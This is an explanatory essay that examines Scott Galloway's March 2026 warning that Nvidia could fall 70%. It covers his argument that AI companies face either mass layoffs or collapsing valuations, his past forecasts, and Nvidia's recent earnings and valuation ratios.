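# Scott Galloway's March 2026 warning that Nvidia could fall 70%

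## What Galloway said, and what is needed to understand it

Nvidia designs most of the chips that run artificial intelligence, and the AI boom made it one of the most valuable companies in the world. In March 2026 Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, argued on a podcast that AI companies could justify their share prices only by destroying jobs on a huge scale. He expected the prices to fall instead, and while making this argument he spoke of Nvidia falling 70%. The financial news site Benzinga put the figure in a headline, and the remark has since circulated as a prediction about Nvidia.

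Galloway teaches at NYU's Stern School of Business, though he reaches most of his audience in other ways. On his website, he introduces himself as a professor of marketing and the host of two podcasts, Prof G and Pivot. Hidden Forces, an interview podcast, credits him with founding nine companies and serving on the boards of The New York Times Company, Urban Outfitters and Panera Bread. In *Corporate Ozempic*, an essay from early 2024, he wrote that many or most of his start-ups survived but that he never managed to build one worth $1 billion. He therefore discusses Nvidia as a businessman and commentator. That is no argument against him, but his exact words matter more than a stock analyst's would, because an analyst's target price normally appears in a research note with the assumptions behind it.

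### The episode and the three versions of the remark

*Inside Economics* is a podcast in which economists from Moody's Analytics, a sister business of the credit-rating agency, discuss economic indicators and the world economy. Episode 263, *Scott Galloway, the Optimistic Pessimist* (2026), came out on March 19 and runs for an hour and two minutes. Mark Zandi, the firm's chief economist, hosted it with his deputy, Cris deRitis, and Marisa DiNatale, who heads global forecasting. The published description starts with the conflict in Iran, moves on to AI, and gives most of its space to the transfer of wealth from young to old through rising asset prices and unaffordable housing. It mentions neither Nvidia nor a crash, so the hosts evidently did not see the episode as a warning about one company's shares.

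The wording in circulation comes from Benzinga's *Nvidia Could Crash Over 70%, Warns Scott Galloway*. Reposts of that report on other sites do not independently confirm the quotation. Benzinga gives the figure in three different ways. Its headline has Nvidia crashing "over 70%", and its opening sentence has stocks like Nvidia falling "by as much as 70%". It quotes Galloway himself as saying, "If Nvidia goes down 70%, everyone's going to feel it."

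The headline's "over 70%" is the minimum Nvidia might lose, while "as much as 70%" in the sentence under it is the maximum. For a share that costs $200, a fall of over 70% means a price below $60, but a fall of as much as 70% means a price of $60 or higher, and could include a drop to only $150. Both versions also say "could", which is a weak claim because almost any share could fall that far. Only the third version is in Galloway's own words, and in it he does not say that Nvidia will fall.

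### A conditional and a forecast

Galloway's sentence links a consequence (everyone feels it) to an event (Nvidia down 70%), whereas a forecast is a claim about the event itself. A person can be sure of the link while thinking the event unlikely, just as an engineer can say that a town will flood if its dam breaks while thinking the dam perfectly sound.

Galloway's sentence doesn't indicate how likely the fall is, so two economists could both sincerely repeat it while holding very different forecasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both see a 95% chance of harm across the whole economy if Nvidia falls 70%, but one gives the fall itself a 5% chance and the other gives it 50%. The first then puts the probability of both the fall and the harm at just under 5% (0.05 × 0.95), while the second puts it at nearly 48% (0.50 × 0.95).

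Galloway also gives no probability, date or starting price for Nvidia's fall, so his warning can't be properly scored later. The starting price alone can decide whether the warning came true. Suppose a $200 share climbs to $300 in the months after a warning and then drops to $90. It has fallen 70% from its high, but only 55% from the price at which a listener could have sold on the day of the warning. This choice matters for Nvidia because its shares peaked in October 2026, seven months after the episode.

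Still, the remark was more than idle speculation. Benzinga reports that Galloway set out two possibilities for AI companies, huge job losses or a severe fall in their share prices, and strongly believed in the second. He also compared the potential fall with Amazon's in the dot-com bust of the early 2000s, which Benzinga puts at 97%. Citing a precedent suggests that he took the possibility seriously. (Benzinga also says he called the fall "imminent", but that is its paraphrase, not a quotation.) He was probably forecasting a large fall in AI shares as a group, and used a 70% drop in Nvidia to convey how large it might be and how widely people would feel it. That is still a strong claim, though much weaker than the headline.

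His other statements from the period fit this reading. He had been issuing warnings for months, and they differed in their triggers and in how firmly he committed to them. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported another conditional warning, that a financial collapse at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would leave investors with "nowhere to hide". About a week later *A top finance professor recommends putting money into baseball cards* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported another stark warning from him about the economy and an even bleaker view from Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at the same university. Montgomery Investment Management, an Australian fund manager, described a 2026 scenario in which trouble starts with expensive oil, spreads through emerging markets, and $10 trillion of market value disappears.

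Two days before the Moody's episode, Lichtenberg (2026) published an article headlined *Scott Galloway wants the stock market to crash*. Wanting a crash is different from expecting one, but the wish fits the podcast's main theme. If high asset prices shut young people out, a fall in those prices could help them. The wish also gives listeners some reason for caution, because people tend to overestimate the chances of what they hope for.

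Galloway came closest to a real forecast in June. Phillips (2026), in *Scott Galloway Predicts AI Valuations Will Crater 50-70% Within 24 Months*, quotes him weighing "labor chaos" against valuations coming down "by 50, 60, 70%" and concluding, "I absolutely think it's the latter." That sentence also begins with an "if", but the "if" only sets out the alternatives, and Galloway then picks one. He was talking about AI valuations in general, and the 24-month limit is Phillips's wording. Even so, the June statement is a better prediction to test than the March one.

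Benzinga's headline also included the phrase "Corporate Ozempic", which Galloway had been using for two years. The drug Ozempic causes weight loss by reducing appetite, and his 2024 essay argued that AI was reducing companies' appetite for hiring. That essay was more optimistic than his 2026 warning. He expected share prices to jump once chief executives admitted they were doing this, and he thought AI would eventually create jobs.

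### What Nvidia sells, and who buys it

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Video games need GPUs to draw moving pictures. AI developers need them because training and running a model both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, many of which can be done at once. Galloway (2024) wrote in *Bubble.ai* that five years earlier Nvidia had been a second-tier chip company, known for sharper pictures in the game Call of Duty. By May 2024 it held 80% of the market for AI chips and was the third most valuable company in the world. Its sales to data centers, the buildings full of computers where AI models run, had risen 427% in a year.

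Nvidia's most important customers are few and very large. They include the hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta), the neoclouds (newer companies such as CoreWeave that buy AI chips and rent them out) and AI developers. According to Galloway's essay, Meta and Microsoft were tied as the largest corporate buyers of Nvidia's GPUs in early 2024. For all these customers, the chips are capital spending, meaning money spent on lasting assets in the hope of later income. A company can postpone this spending when the income disappoints.

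Some of these customers also depend on Nvidia for money, an arrangement called vendor financing. In November 2026 the economist Dean Baker, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, wrote in *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News* that most of Nvidia's chips appeared to go to companies that Nvidia supported by buying their shares, lending to them or guaranteeing their loans.

### Market capitalization, P/E, revenue multiple and correction

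One imaginary chip company is enough to explain the terms. It has 100 million shares, and each costs $200.

Its **market capitalization** is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, here $20 billion. The share price comes from the latest trades, which involve only a small fraction of the shares. The owners could not all sell at $200, and nobody ever paid $20 billion into the company. A company's market capitalization can therefore fall by billions in a week without the company losing any cash.

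The **price-to-earnings ratio**, or P/E, is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. If the company earned $500 million last year, or $5 a share, its $200 share price gives a P/E of 40, which means a buyer pays $40 for each dollar of annual profit. Buyers accept a high ratio when they expect profits to grow. A "forward" P/E uses forecast profit instead of last year's, so if analysts expect $8 a share next year, the forward P/E is 25. A growing company's shares appear cheaper the further ahead the forecast year is.

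In an essay on his site, Galloway wrote that ten leading technology stocks, including Nvidia, were valued at 35 times the profits expected 24 months ahead, compared with 52 times forward profits for the top ten stocks in 2000, at the height of the dot-com bubble. He concluded that valuations were high but below historic peaks. He doesn't say how far ahead the profits in the 2000 figure were forecast. If it was only one year, the gap would be smaller when measured over the same period.

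The **revenue multiple** divides market capitalization by a year's sales. With sales of $1 billion, the imaginary chip company trades at 20 times revenue. Investors use this measure when a company has no profit to divide by. Phillips mentions Quantinuum, which went public in June 2026 at a valuation of more than $15 billion after a year with $30.9 million in revenue. That is a multiple of at least 485, and since the company lost about $516 million, it had no meaningful P/E. But the revenue multiple ignores how much of each dollar of sales a company keeps as profit. The imaginary company keeps 50 cents, so 20 times revenue is 40 times profit. If it kept only 5 cents, the same revenue multiple would mean a P/E of 400.

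A **correction** is conventionally a fall in prices of at least 10% from a recent high, such as a drop from $200 to $180. The 70% fall Galloway warned of would take a $200 share to $60, and the price would then have to more than triple to return to $200.

The share price equals profit per share multiplied by the P/E, so a 70% fall can come from a drop in either or both. If profit holds at $5 a share, the P/E has to drop from 40 to 12. If profit halves to $2.50, the P/E only has to drop to 24, which is not unusual for a healthy company. Profit and the P/E often fall together, because lower profits tend to make investors less willing to pay a high multiple. A company with a few large customers is particularly exposed to this, because if two or three of them decide to buy less, that can cut its profit and change investors' expectations in the same week.

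Nvidia's shares traded at around $131.40 early on Monday, December 7, 2026, down 5.3% after falling 7.8% on Friday, according to Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026). The company had lost about $2.4 trillion in market capitalization since its October peak and had just delayed a quarterly financial filing because of what it called "material weaknesses" in its internal controls.

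## Galloway's case: large job losses or much lower valuations

Galloway issued his warning months before Nvidia's accounting troubles came to light, and his argument doesn't depend on them. He starts from the sales that investors must be expecting from AI companies as a group at current share prices. Benzinga reports that he said on the Moody's podcast that these companies make up roughly 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In an October 2025 essay, he wrote that the ten biggest companies made up 40% of the index, so he seems to treat the two groups as the same.

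### The argument step by step

Galloway usually compresses the argument into a sentence or two. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The share prices of the leading AI companies make sense only if their revenue grows enormously within a few years.
2. Business customers will pay that much for AI only if it saves them at least as much, because AI has so far given them little that is new to sell.
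3. The biggest cost AI can cut is payroll, so savings on that scale mean millions of layoffs.
4. Layoffs on that scale are not happening, and probably won't happen in time.
5. So the revenue won't arrive in time either, and share prices have to fall.

Galloway's argument requires only that AI pay off more slowly than investors expect, not that it fail. According to the Brazilian business site NeoFeed, he wrote in another essay, "1999.AI", that he was as optimistic about AI as he had been about the internet in 1999, but had learned "not to confuse valuation with value".

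Galloway has estimated the revenue that investors expect. In the October essay, he wrote that ten leading technology companies needed AI to bring in $1 trillion, through higher revenue or lower costs, within two years. Galloway (2025), in *2026 Predictions*, wrote that Nvidia's price alone assumed another $800 billion of revenue over five years, as much as Apple, IBM, Meta and Tesla take in together. He doesn't show how he derived either number. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Scott Galloway fears a market crash or social crisis*, reports a larger estimate from Aswath Damodaran, Galloway's colleague in finance, that AI products and services must bring in about $4 trillion to justify the investment. They were bringing in tens of billions at the time. The three estimates cover different companies and periods, so they don't confirm one another, but each is far above what AI was earning.

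Galloway told listeners that the only visible return on AI spending so far was "efficiencies", which he called "Latin for layoffs". In a May 2026 essay from his company, Prof G Media, he explained why he doubts mass layoffs will happen. American technology employment grew from 8.7 million in 2020 to 9.6 million in 2023 and then stayed flat, and Meta's planned 10% cut would only return the company to its 2021 headcount. He thinks AI executives who predict mass unemployment are advertising their products.

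### From $1 trillion to ten million jobs

In his October essay, Galloway divides $1 trillion in cost savings by an assumed average white-collar wage of $100,000, which gives 10 million jobs. He says losing that many jobs would raise unemployment by 6%, presumably meaning six percentage points.

The division is correct, but it depends on unstated assumptions. Galloway assumes that customers hand every dollar they save to the AI companies, which no customer would do, because paying $100,000 for software that replaces a $100,000 employee gains the customer nothing. He also assumes that all the money comes from payroll and that all the jobs are American, although these companies sell worldwide. The $100,000 covers only wages, and an employer that cuts a job also saves payroll taxes and health insurance.

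The table holds constant Galloway's $1 trillion, treated here as yearly revenue, and his $100,000 per job. It changes the other assumptions one at a time, using invented fractions.

| Assumptions | American payroll savings needed | American jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Galloway's: all revenue comes from American payrolls, and customers pay over everything they save | $1 trillion | 10 million |
| Customers pay over only half of what they save | $2 trillion | 20 million |
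| As above, but half the revenue has nothing to do with payroll | $1 trillion | 10 million |
| As above, and half the payroll savings occur abroad | $500 billion | 5 million |

The answer varies by a factor of four, so 10 million is a rough estimate. Even the lowest figure is a lot of jobs to lose in two years.

By 2026 Galloway had lowered his own number. The AI Corner's *Scott Galloway*, a newsletter summary of a live recording of his podcast, has him starting from 155 million American workers, of whom about 75 million are vulnerable to AI. To justify AI valuations, 5 to 7 million of them would have to lose their jobs within two or three years. He calls this roughly 10% labor destruction, though it is 7% to 9% of the vulnerable workers and under 5% of all workers. (The newsletter also values the vulnerable payroll at $5 trillion, but 75 million people at $100,000 each cost $7.5 trillion.)

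The lower number weakens his case a little, because smaller job losses from AI are harder to rule out. Employers might get much of the way to 5 million over three years by not replacing people who leave, which would cause little of the "labor chaos" he describes.

### Other ways to earn the money

The argument also fails if AI companies can earn the revenue without mass layoffs. Galloway partly concedes that they might. His May 2026 essay describes three scenarios: the bubble bursts, AI disrupts work faster than people can adapt, or AI delivers what its makers promised but more slowly. The third scenario involves neither a crash nor a jobs crisis.

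The most obvious way to pay for AI without cutting jobs is to sell new products. A drug company that discovers a profitable medicine with AI can cover the bill from sales and dismiss nobody. Phillips reports Galloway's answer that AI has produced no meaningful new source of revenue apart from the language models themselves. That answer is reasonable over two years but weak over ten. Galloway's own predictions for 2026 also include a possible exception in Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, which went from 38,000 paid rides a month in 2023 to a million two years later. He could reply that Waymo sells rides that human drivers used to sell, so its revenue still comes out of drivers' wages.

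Companies could also keep their staff and produce more. In *Corporate Ozempic*, Galloway himself described a copywriter who keeps her job, learns to use an AI tool and writes three times as much. Her employer gains if it can sell the extra work. The May 2026 essay suggests that it often can. Galloway cites Eldar Maksymov, an accounting professor at Arizona State University, who found that the number of accountants, adjusted for population, quadrupled in the 40 years after the first electronic spreadsheet. Galloway expects AI to increase the demand for professional work in the same way. He also recommended Amazon's shares for 2026 partly because he expected robots to let the company double its retail sales by 2033 without adding workers.

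So some of the best material against a choice between large job losses and much lower valuations comes from Galloway himself. He can still argue that these changes take too long, since forty years of growth in accounting can't support a share price that depends on $1 trillion within two years. He can also argue that customers won't keep paying for gains they can't measure. At the live recording, he claimed that finance chiefs could connect only about 5% of AI projects to a return.

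AI companies can also earn money from consumers and advertisers, who don't have to lay anyone off to pay for AI. By Galloway's count, the work-related share of ChatGPT prompts fell from 47% in 2022 to 27% in 2025. He treats this as bad news because investors are counting on AI to transform work. But it also means that people want AI for other purposes, and use at work can still have risen if total use grew enough. His stronger argument is that this revenue is too small. OpenAI projected that it would add $180 billion in revenue over five years, which he compares to the combined revenue of Disney, Fox, Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery and the New York Times. That is still less than a fifth of $1 trillion. Much of the advertising money would also only move around within the group. If an advertiser shifts its budget from Google to ChatGPT, Alphabet loses what OpenAI gains.

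The remaining possibility is that AI companies grow into their valuations late. If investors require a return of 10% a year and all the profits they expected arrive three years late, the shares are worth about 25% less (1 − 1/1.1³). A 50% loss requires a delay of more than seven years, and a 70% loss more than twelve. Phillips, who owns Nvidia and Alphabet shares, expected a fall of 30% to 40% somewhere among the leaders, which by this calculation corresponds to a delay of roughly four to five years. He thought Galloway's range made sense only if the productivity story was "mostly fiction", and he pointed to real demand. OpenAI's finance chief had said that computing capacity was sold out through 2027.

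Galloway can reply that investors don't mark shares down by formula. In *Bubble.ai*, he argued that the cycle that drives prices up also drives them down, only faster, as speculators rush to sell. That is plausible, since the market has often behaved that way. But then his estimate of a 50% to 70% fall is based on crowd behavior and precedent. The jobs argument gives a reason to expect a fall but very little basis for estimating its size.

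Layoffs and a crash could also happen together. AI might eliminate millions of jobs while competition forces its makers to sell it cheaply, so that customers keep the savings. Galloway has predicted that China will flood the American market with inexpensive models, and NeoFeed reports that he compares AI to electricity, which enriched its users more than its manufacturers. A crash could also cause layoffs. His May 2026 essay quotes Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, who observed that travel agents lost their jobs in the dot-com bust, not in the boom before it. If both can happen, mass layoffs wouldn't necessarily keep share prices up, so Galloway's forecast of a fall is better supported than his claim that it must be one or the other.

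### How his view developed

In February 2024, when technology companies were reporting record profits while cutting staff, Galloway argued in *Corporate Ozempic* that over-hiring during the pandemic no longer explained the layoffs. He thought AI was behind more of them than chief executives would admit. He wrote that managers could use AI to take on new work without hiring anyone, which he called "growth without calories". By May 2026 he was arguing nearly the reverse, that companies were blaming AI for cuts caused by over-hiring, tariffs and inflation. Circumstances may have changed in two years, but the later essay doesn't mention the earlier one.

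Galloway made the valuation half of his case in *Bubble.ai*, from May 2024. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had together gained $3 trillion in market capitalization during the AI boom, while forecasts put their AI revenue for that year at $20 billion. Investors were therefore paying 150 times revenue for the AI business, compared with 4 to 10 times revenue for these companies before. Galloway calculated that the three needed another $500 billion in annual sales. He compared Nvidia to Cisco, the internet equipment maker whose shares rose 40-fold between 1995 and 2000 and then crashed. He wrote that he did not know when the bubble would burst.

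The layoffs and the revenue gap came together in the October 2025 essay, which presents them as the two possible outcomes. It also lists warning signs for an AI bubble. Most of these come from Azeem Azhar, founder of the research newsletter Exponential View, and the researcher Nathan Warren. They would worry if:

- AI capital spending passed 2% of American GDP (they put it at about 1.3%)
- businesses or consumers cut their AI spending for a sustained period
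- P/E ratios reached 50 to 60 (Galloway's figure for the ten leading companies was 35, on profits forecast two years ahead)
- companies' own cash covered less than a quarter of their capital spending.

Azhar and Warren concluded that AI was still a boom, and on the two signs given as numbers, it was well short of the danger level. Galloway borrowed their framework but was more worried than they were. He added other signs, including deals in which Nvidia finances its customers and the chance of another cheap Chinese model like DeepSeek's. He also cited a 2018 study that found that 37 of 51 innovations between 1825 and 2000 had bubbles.

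His warnings then became more frequent, and the deadlines moved. In a Pivot episode from around this time, described in Mediaite's *Scott Galloway Warns Stock Market Is a ‘Late-Stage Bubble’*, he suggested that the bubble might burst in two years and said the timing was the hard part. In mid-November 2025, according to Lichtenberg, he predicted that within 12 months there would be either chaos in the labor markets or the seven largest technology companies would be "cut in half". That deadline passed in November 2026. The prediction covered all seven companies, so Nvidia's fall alone can't show whether he was right.

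The event Galloway expects to trigger a crash has also changed. In 2024 he expected a large company outside technology, such as Walmart, to announce that AI wasn't paying off. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Scott Galloway warns of ‘nowhere to hide’ in markets*, reports that his best guess had become the collapse of OpenAI. In December 2025 it was China, and in 2026 it was again a chief executive scaling back, this time followed by Nvidia's first disappointing earnings report. Any of these could start a crash, but a forecaster who has named three different triggers can easily claim afterwards that he named the right one.

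The 70% figure for Nvidia also predates the Moody's episode. A Prof G Media newsletter from late November 2025 warned of "massive destruction" across the market if Nvidia dropped 60% or 70%, and added that most high-flying stocks eventually do. That makes the March remark look more like a belief about Nvidia than its conditional phrasing suggests, though the newsletter didn't say when the drop would happen.

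In June 2026, Galloway forecast that AI valuations would fall 50% to 70% within 24 months, or by about the start of June 2028. Phillips and The AI Corner both report the 24 months, which makes it more likely that Galloway said it, although neither quotes him giving the number. The forecast doesn't define "AI valuations", which could include companies that were private at the time, such as OpenAI. The fair starting point is June 2026 prices, since measuring from Nvidia's October peak would favor him.

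### His earlier forecasts

Galloway publishes predictions every year and grades them himself. He said his 2025 forecasts had the most direct hits in a decade. In *2022 Predictions Review*, Galloway (2022) sorted that year's results into right, sort of right, wrong and completely wrong, which is more than most commentators do. But someone who grades his own work can be generous about what counts as right, so the forecasts with a price or a date are more informative.

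His best-known correct prediction is Amazon's purchase of Whole Foods in 2017. LXA Hub's *Who is Scott Galloway?* says that Amazon announced the $13.4 billion deal four days after the podcast episode in which he raised the idea. He had also named other possible targets at the time, saying he believed Amazon would buy "a Macy's or Carrefour or something like that". He was also right about WeWork, the office-rental company. He called its $47 billion valuation an illusion in 2019, and WeWork abandoned its stock market listing that autumn. One of his forecasts for 2022 was headed "Fundamentals and Valuations Reunite", and technology shares fell heavily that year.

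Galloway has had mixed results as a stock picker. He chose Meta as the large technology company that would beat its peers in 2023, and its shares nearly tripled. His 2024 choice, Alphabet, rose by about a third but trailed Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Tesla.

His misses include several forecasts that an expensive technology company would fall. He predicted that Amazon would decline in value, and in November 2015 he admitted that he had been wrong (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015). He expected Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to lose half its value in 2019, but it doubled. He was furthest off with Tesla. NYU Stern's *Professor Scott Galloway's prediction that Tesla will be acquired is featured* quotes his prediction that within 12 months Tesla would be "sub $100 per share" and another company would probably buy it. AlphaStreet pointed out in 2019 that neither had happened. That October he put Tesla on a list of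 companies that would disappear or lose at least 80% of their value. Within weeks Tesla reported a profit, its shares passed $300, and he wrote on Twitter, "I was wrong on Tesla!", according to Teslarati.

This sample is small and drawn from press coverage and his own reviews, so it can't provide a reliable hit rate. It also does little to support his reputation for predicting the dot-com crash. The AI Corner introduces him as someone who called that crash at a faculty meeting, but in *Bubble.ai* he recalls that his own company hired 100 people during the boom, assuming like everyone else that revenue would follow, and that he then had to lay off half of them.

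The Tesla forecast is the closest parallel to Galloway's case about AI, because in both he compared a company's valuation with its sales and concluded that the price couldn't last. In *2020 Predictions*, he calculated that Tesla's market capitalization was $280,000 for every car it produced, against $6,000 at Ford and General Motors, a ratio of about 47 to 1. In December 2025 he made a similar comparison using cars sold, and the ratio was 77 to 1.

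## The opposing case: Nvidia's profits support its price

Galloway judged Tesla's price by the number of cars it made, and he judges AI companies mostly by their revenue. Neither measure accounts for profit. Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit in the quarter to October 2026, so people who reject the bubble comparison start there. Relative to profit, its shares were priced much like the average large American company's at their October high, and at roughly half that level after they fell.

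Steve Eisman, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, made this argument a little over two weeks before Galloway's Moody's episode. According to Benzinga's *'Big Short' Legend Steve Eisman Calls Nvidia's 73% Revenue Growth 'Incredible'* (2026), he pointed out on his podcast that Nvidia had a forward P/E of about 25, against 21.6 for the S&P 500. Buyers were paying only 16% more for a dollar of Nvidia's expected profit than for a dollar of the index's, although Nvidia's profits were growing three times as fast. Eisman said the multiple "expresses all the doubts now surrounding AI". If he was right, investors had already lowered the share price to account for concerns like Galloway's.

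Before Nvidia reported in February, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave it a 93% chance of beating profit forecasts but only a 25% chance of ending the month above $200 a share. It beat the forecasts and ended the month at $177. Eisman worried less about Nvidia than about software companies that AI might replace and about the investment funds that had lent them money.

### Results through fiscal 2027

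Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2027 covers most of calendar 2026. Eisman was discussing the last quarter of fiscal 2026, when Nvidia had revenue of $68.1 billion (Nvidia, 2026). The table shows the three quarters since then. The April figures come from TelecomTV's *Nvidia announces financial results for first quarter fiscal 2027* (2026) and ICTbusiness' *NVIDIA Breaks More Records in Fiscal Q1*. The later figures come mostly from the results Nvidia published on November 17.

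| Quarter ended | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Net income | Profit per share | Adjusted profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 85% | $58.3 billion | $2.39 | $1.87 |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% | $59.7 billion | $2.46 | $2.22 |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | $65.3 billion | $2.70 | $2.68 |

Net income is profit after all costs and taxes. In April it included large gains on shares that Nvidia owned in other companies, as augustcool, in *Corporate Earnings Summary*, points out, which helps explain why the adjusted figure was so much lower. The adjusted figures are a better guide to the chip business, and they rose 43% in two quarters. By October the two measures nearly agreed, so investment gains do little to flatter the latest profit. (The weaknesses in Nvidia's financial controls cast a separate doubt on all these numbers.)

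Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter also beat analysts' average forecast of $109.1 billion by nearly $7 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). For the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, excluding any sales of data center processors to China. Analysts had expected $125.1 billion.

Much of the forecast growth comes from an extra week in the January quarter, according to Nvidia's outlook, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Revenue of $130 billion would be 12% more than in the October quarter, but only 4% more per week, because the January quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Nvidia also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. With operating expenses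 of about $11 billion, that would leave an operating profit of roughly $82 billion, about 2% less per week than in the October quarter. But Nvidia tends to forecast low. In August it forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and took in 7% more.

The longer forecast matters more to the case against Galloway. In August Nvidia forecast a full year ahead for the first time, predicting that revenue would grow 70% in fiscal 2028. Analysts had expected 44%, or about $570 billion, according to Gerut's *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (2026). Nvidia raised its forecast to 75% in November, days after its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, repeated the 75% forecast on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). By then the board had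 reinstated Huang.

Galloway complained that investors were pricing in another $800 billion of revenue within five years. Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 was about $216 billion. Adding the January forecast to the three reported quarters gives about $424 billion for fiscal 2027, and 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 to about $741 billion. If Nvidia meets its forecast, it will have added about $525 billion in two years, nearly two-thirds of the $800 billion.

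Nvidia's profits seriously weaken the part of Galloway's argument that deals with Nvidia alone. They weaken the rest less, because Nvidia's revenue is its customers' spending. Microsoft or OpenAI buys chips because it expects to earn money from AI, whether or not it has earned any yet.

Huang attributes the demand to a shift toward AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves rather than answering one question at a time. He told analysts in August that an agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a human user. He imagined Nvidia's approximately 40,000 employees working alongside as many as 4 million agents that run continuously. He also said demand was growing by more than 70%, and that supply shortages were holding back sales.

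Nvidia's customer base has broadened too. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, divides data center revenue for the October quarter into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from everyone else, including neoclouds and industrial companies. Revenue from the second group nearly tripled in a year and accounted for more than half of the growth. This broader base makes Nvidia safer if one kind of customer stops buying, but only if the newer customers can pay, and Nvidia helps finance some of them.

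### Half the price, twice the profit

Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in the October quarter, or $10.80 a year at that rate. Its shares reached $243.40 in October, 22.5 times that annual figure, and closed at $125.53 on November 20, 11.6 times the figure.

Multiplying one quarter's earnings by four overstates the past year's earnings and will understate the coming year's if Nvidia earns more, as it expects to. A more cautious method is to add up the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and assume that the fourth only matches the third. That gives earnings of $10.25 a share and P/Es of 23.7 and 12.2, which are close to the results of the simpler method.

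If a company's price halves while its profit doubles, its P/E falls by three-quarters. The imaginary chip company from earlier, with a $200 share and $5 of profit, would go from a P/E of 40 to 10. Nvidia's P/E fell less than that because its profit took a year to double, while its price fell 48% in weeks. The latest profit figures rose slightly during those weeks, so the whole price drop came from a lower P/E. Investors may have expected profits to shrink later, distrusted the reported ones, or wanted a bigger discount for owning a company in turmoil.

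A buyer who believes the profits will last would see the fall as an opportunity. At $125.53, a year's profit of $10.80 is 8.6% of the share price, so Nvidia would earn back its price in less than 12 years even if profits never grew. If it meets its fiscal 2028 forecast at similar profit margins, it will earn about $17 a share, putting the P/E at that price between 7 and 8. Ken Mahoney, who runs an asset management firm, took roughly this view on the day Huang resigned. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (Almazora, 2026) quotes him crediting Nvidia with "tremendous earnings power" and suggesting that patient investors might benefit from the bad news. The research firm Bernstein, by contrast, halved its price target.

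A lower price also lets Nvidia buy back more shares for the same money, which divides future profits among fewer shares. At the end of October it had board approval to spend another $227.3 billion on buybacks. That would have bought just under 4% of the company at the October high, but would buy about 7.5% at $125.53.

Still, a modest P/E has not protected buyers from losses in the months since Eisman spoke. At the end of February, the shares cost $177 and had a forward P/E of 25, which implied that analysts expected a profit of about $7 per share for the year ahead. Nvidia's adjusted profit was $6.77 per share in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 alone, and a fourth quarter like the third would bring the total to $9.45. On that total, someone who bought at $177 paid less than 19 times the year's profit, rather than the expected 25. Yet by December 7 the shares had fallen to about $131.40,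 and that buyer had lost about a quarter of the investment.

### A low P/E at the top of a cycle

The main objection to this argument is that Nvidia's current profits may be unusually high. A P/E reflects a single year's profits, and some industries have very good years followed by very bad ones. When profits peak in a boom, investors who expect a slump won't pay much for them, so the shares look cheapest just before profits collapse. At the bottom, the same shares can look very expensive because there is hardly any profit.

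Makers of chips and other industrial equipment are prone to such cycles because their customers can delay purchases. A cloud company with a million GPUs can run them for another year instead of ordering more. Eisman called the hyperscalers' spending both Nvidia's greatest advantage and its biggest risk. Four of them had planned $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $450 billion the year before. If that spending doesn't pay off, they can cut it, and the profits used to calculate Nvidia's P/E would then disappear.

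The table below shows what would happen if Nvidia's sales fell by half. It starts from the October quarter and keeps operating expenses at $9.2 billion, since costs such as engineers' salaries wouldn't fall with orders. The two downturns assume a tax rate of 17%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast range. The last column also assumes that the gross margin drops to an invented but plausible 60%. Nvidia can charge high prices while chips are scarce, but in a slump customers could bargain or wait for a discount.

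| | October 2026 quarter | Sales halve | Sales halve and gross margin falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $57.9 billion | $57.9 billion |
| Gross profit | $86.6 billion | $43.3 billion | $34.7 billion |
| Operating income | $77.5 billion | $34.1 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Net income | $65.3 billion | $28.3 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Profit per share, times four | $10.80 | $4.68 | $3.51 |
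| P/E at $125.53 | 12 | 27 | 36 |
| P/E at $243.40 | 23 | 52 | 69 |

In the last column, sales fall by half but profit falls by two-thirds, which raises the P/E from 12 to 36. In the middle column, halved sales would have given Nvidia a P/E of 52 at the October high, coincidentally the same as Galloway's figure for the leading stocks of 2000. So whether Nvidia looked like an ordinary large company or a dot-com stock depended on whether its sales would last.

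If Nvidia's sales fell by half, they would only return to their level in the autumn of 2025, when quarterly revenue was $57.0 billion. Customers could cause that drop without abandoning AI, just by cutting their spending to what it was a year earlier.

This scenario also provides a basis for Galloway's 70% figure, which his jobs argument does not. If Nvidia earned $3.51 a share and investors paid the S&P 500's March multiple of 21.6, its shares would cost about $76, or 69% below the October high. Investors who saw the slump as temporary would probably pay a higher multiple because they would expect earnings to recover, just as they pay a low multiple in a boom because they expect earnings to fall. A 70% fall would therefore require them to believe that much of the lost business won't return.

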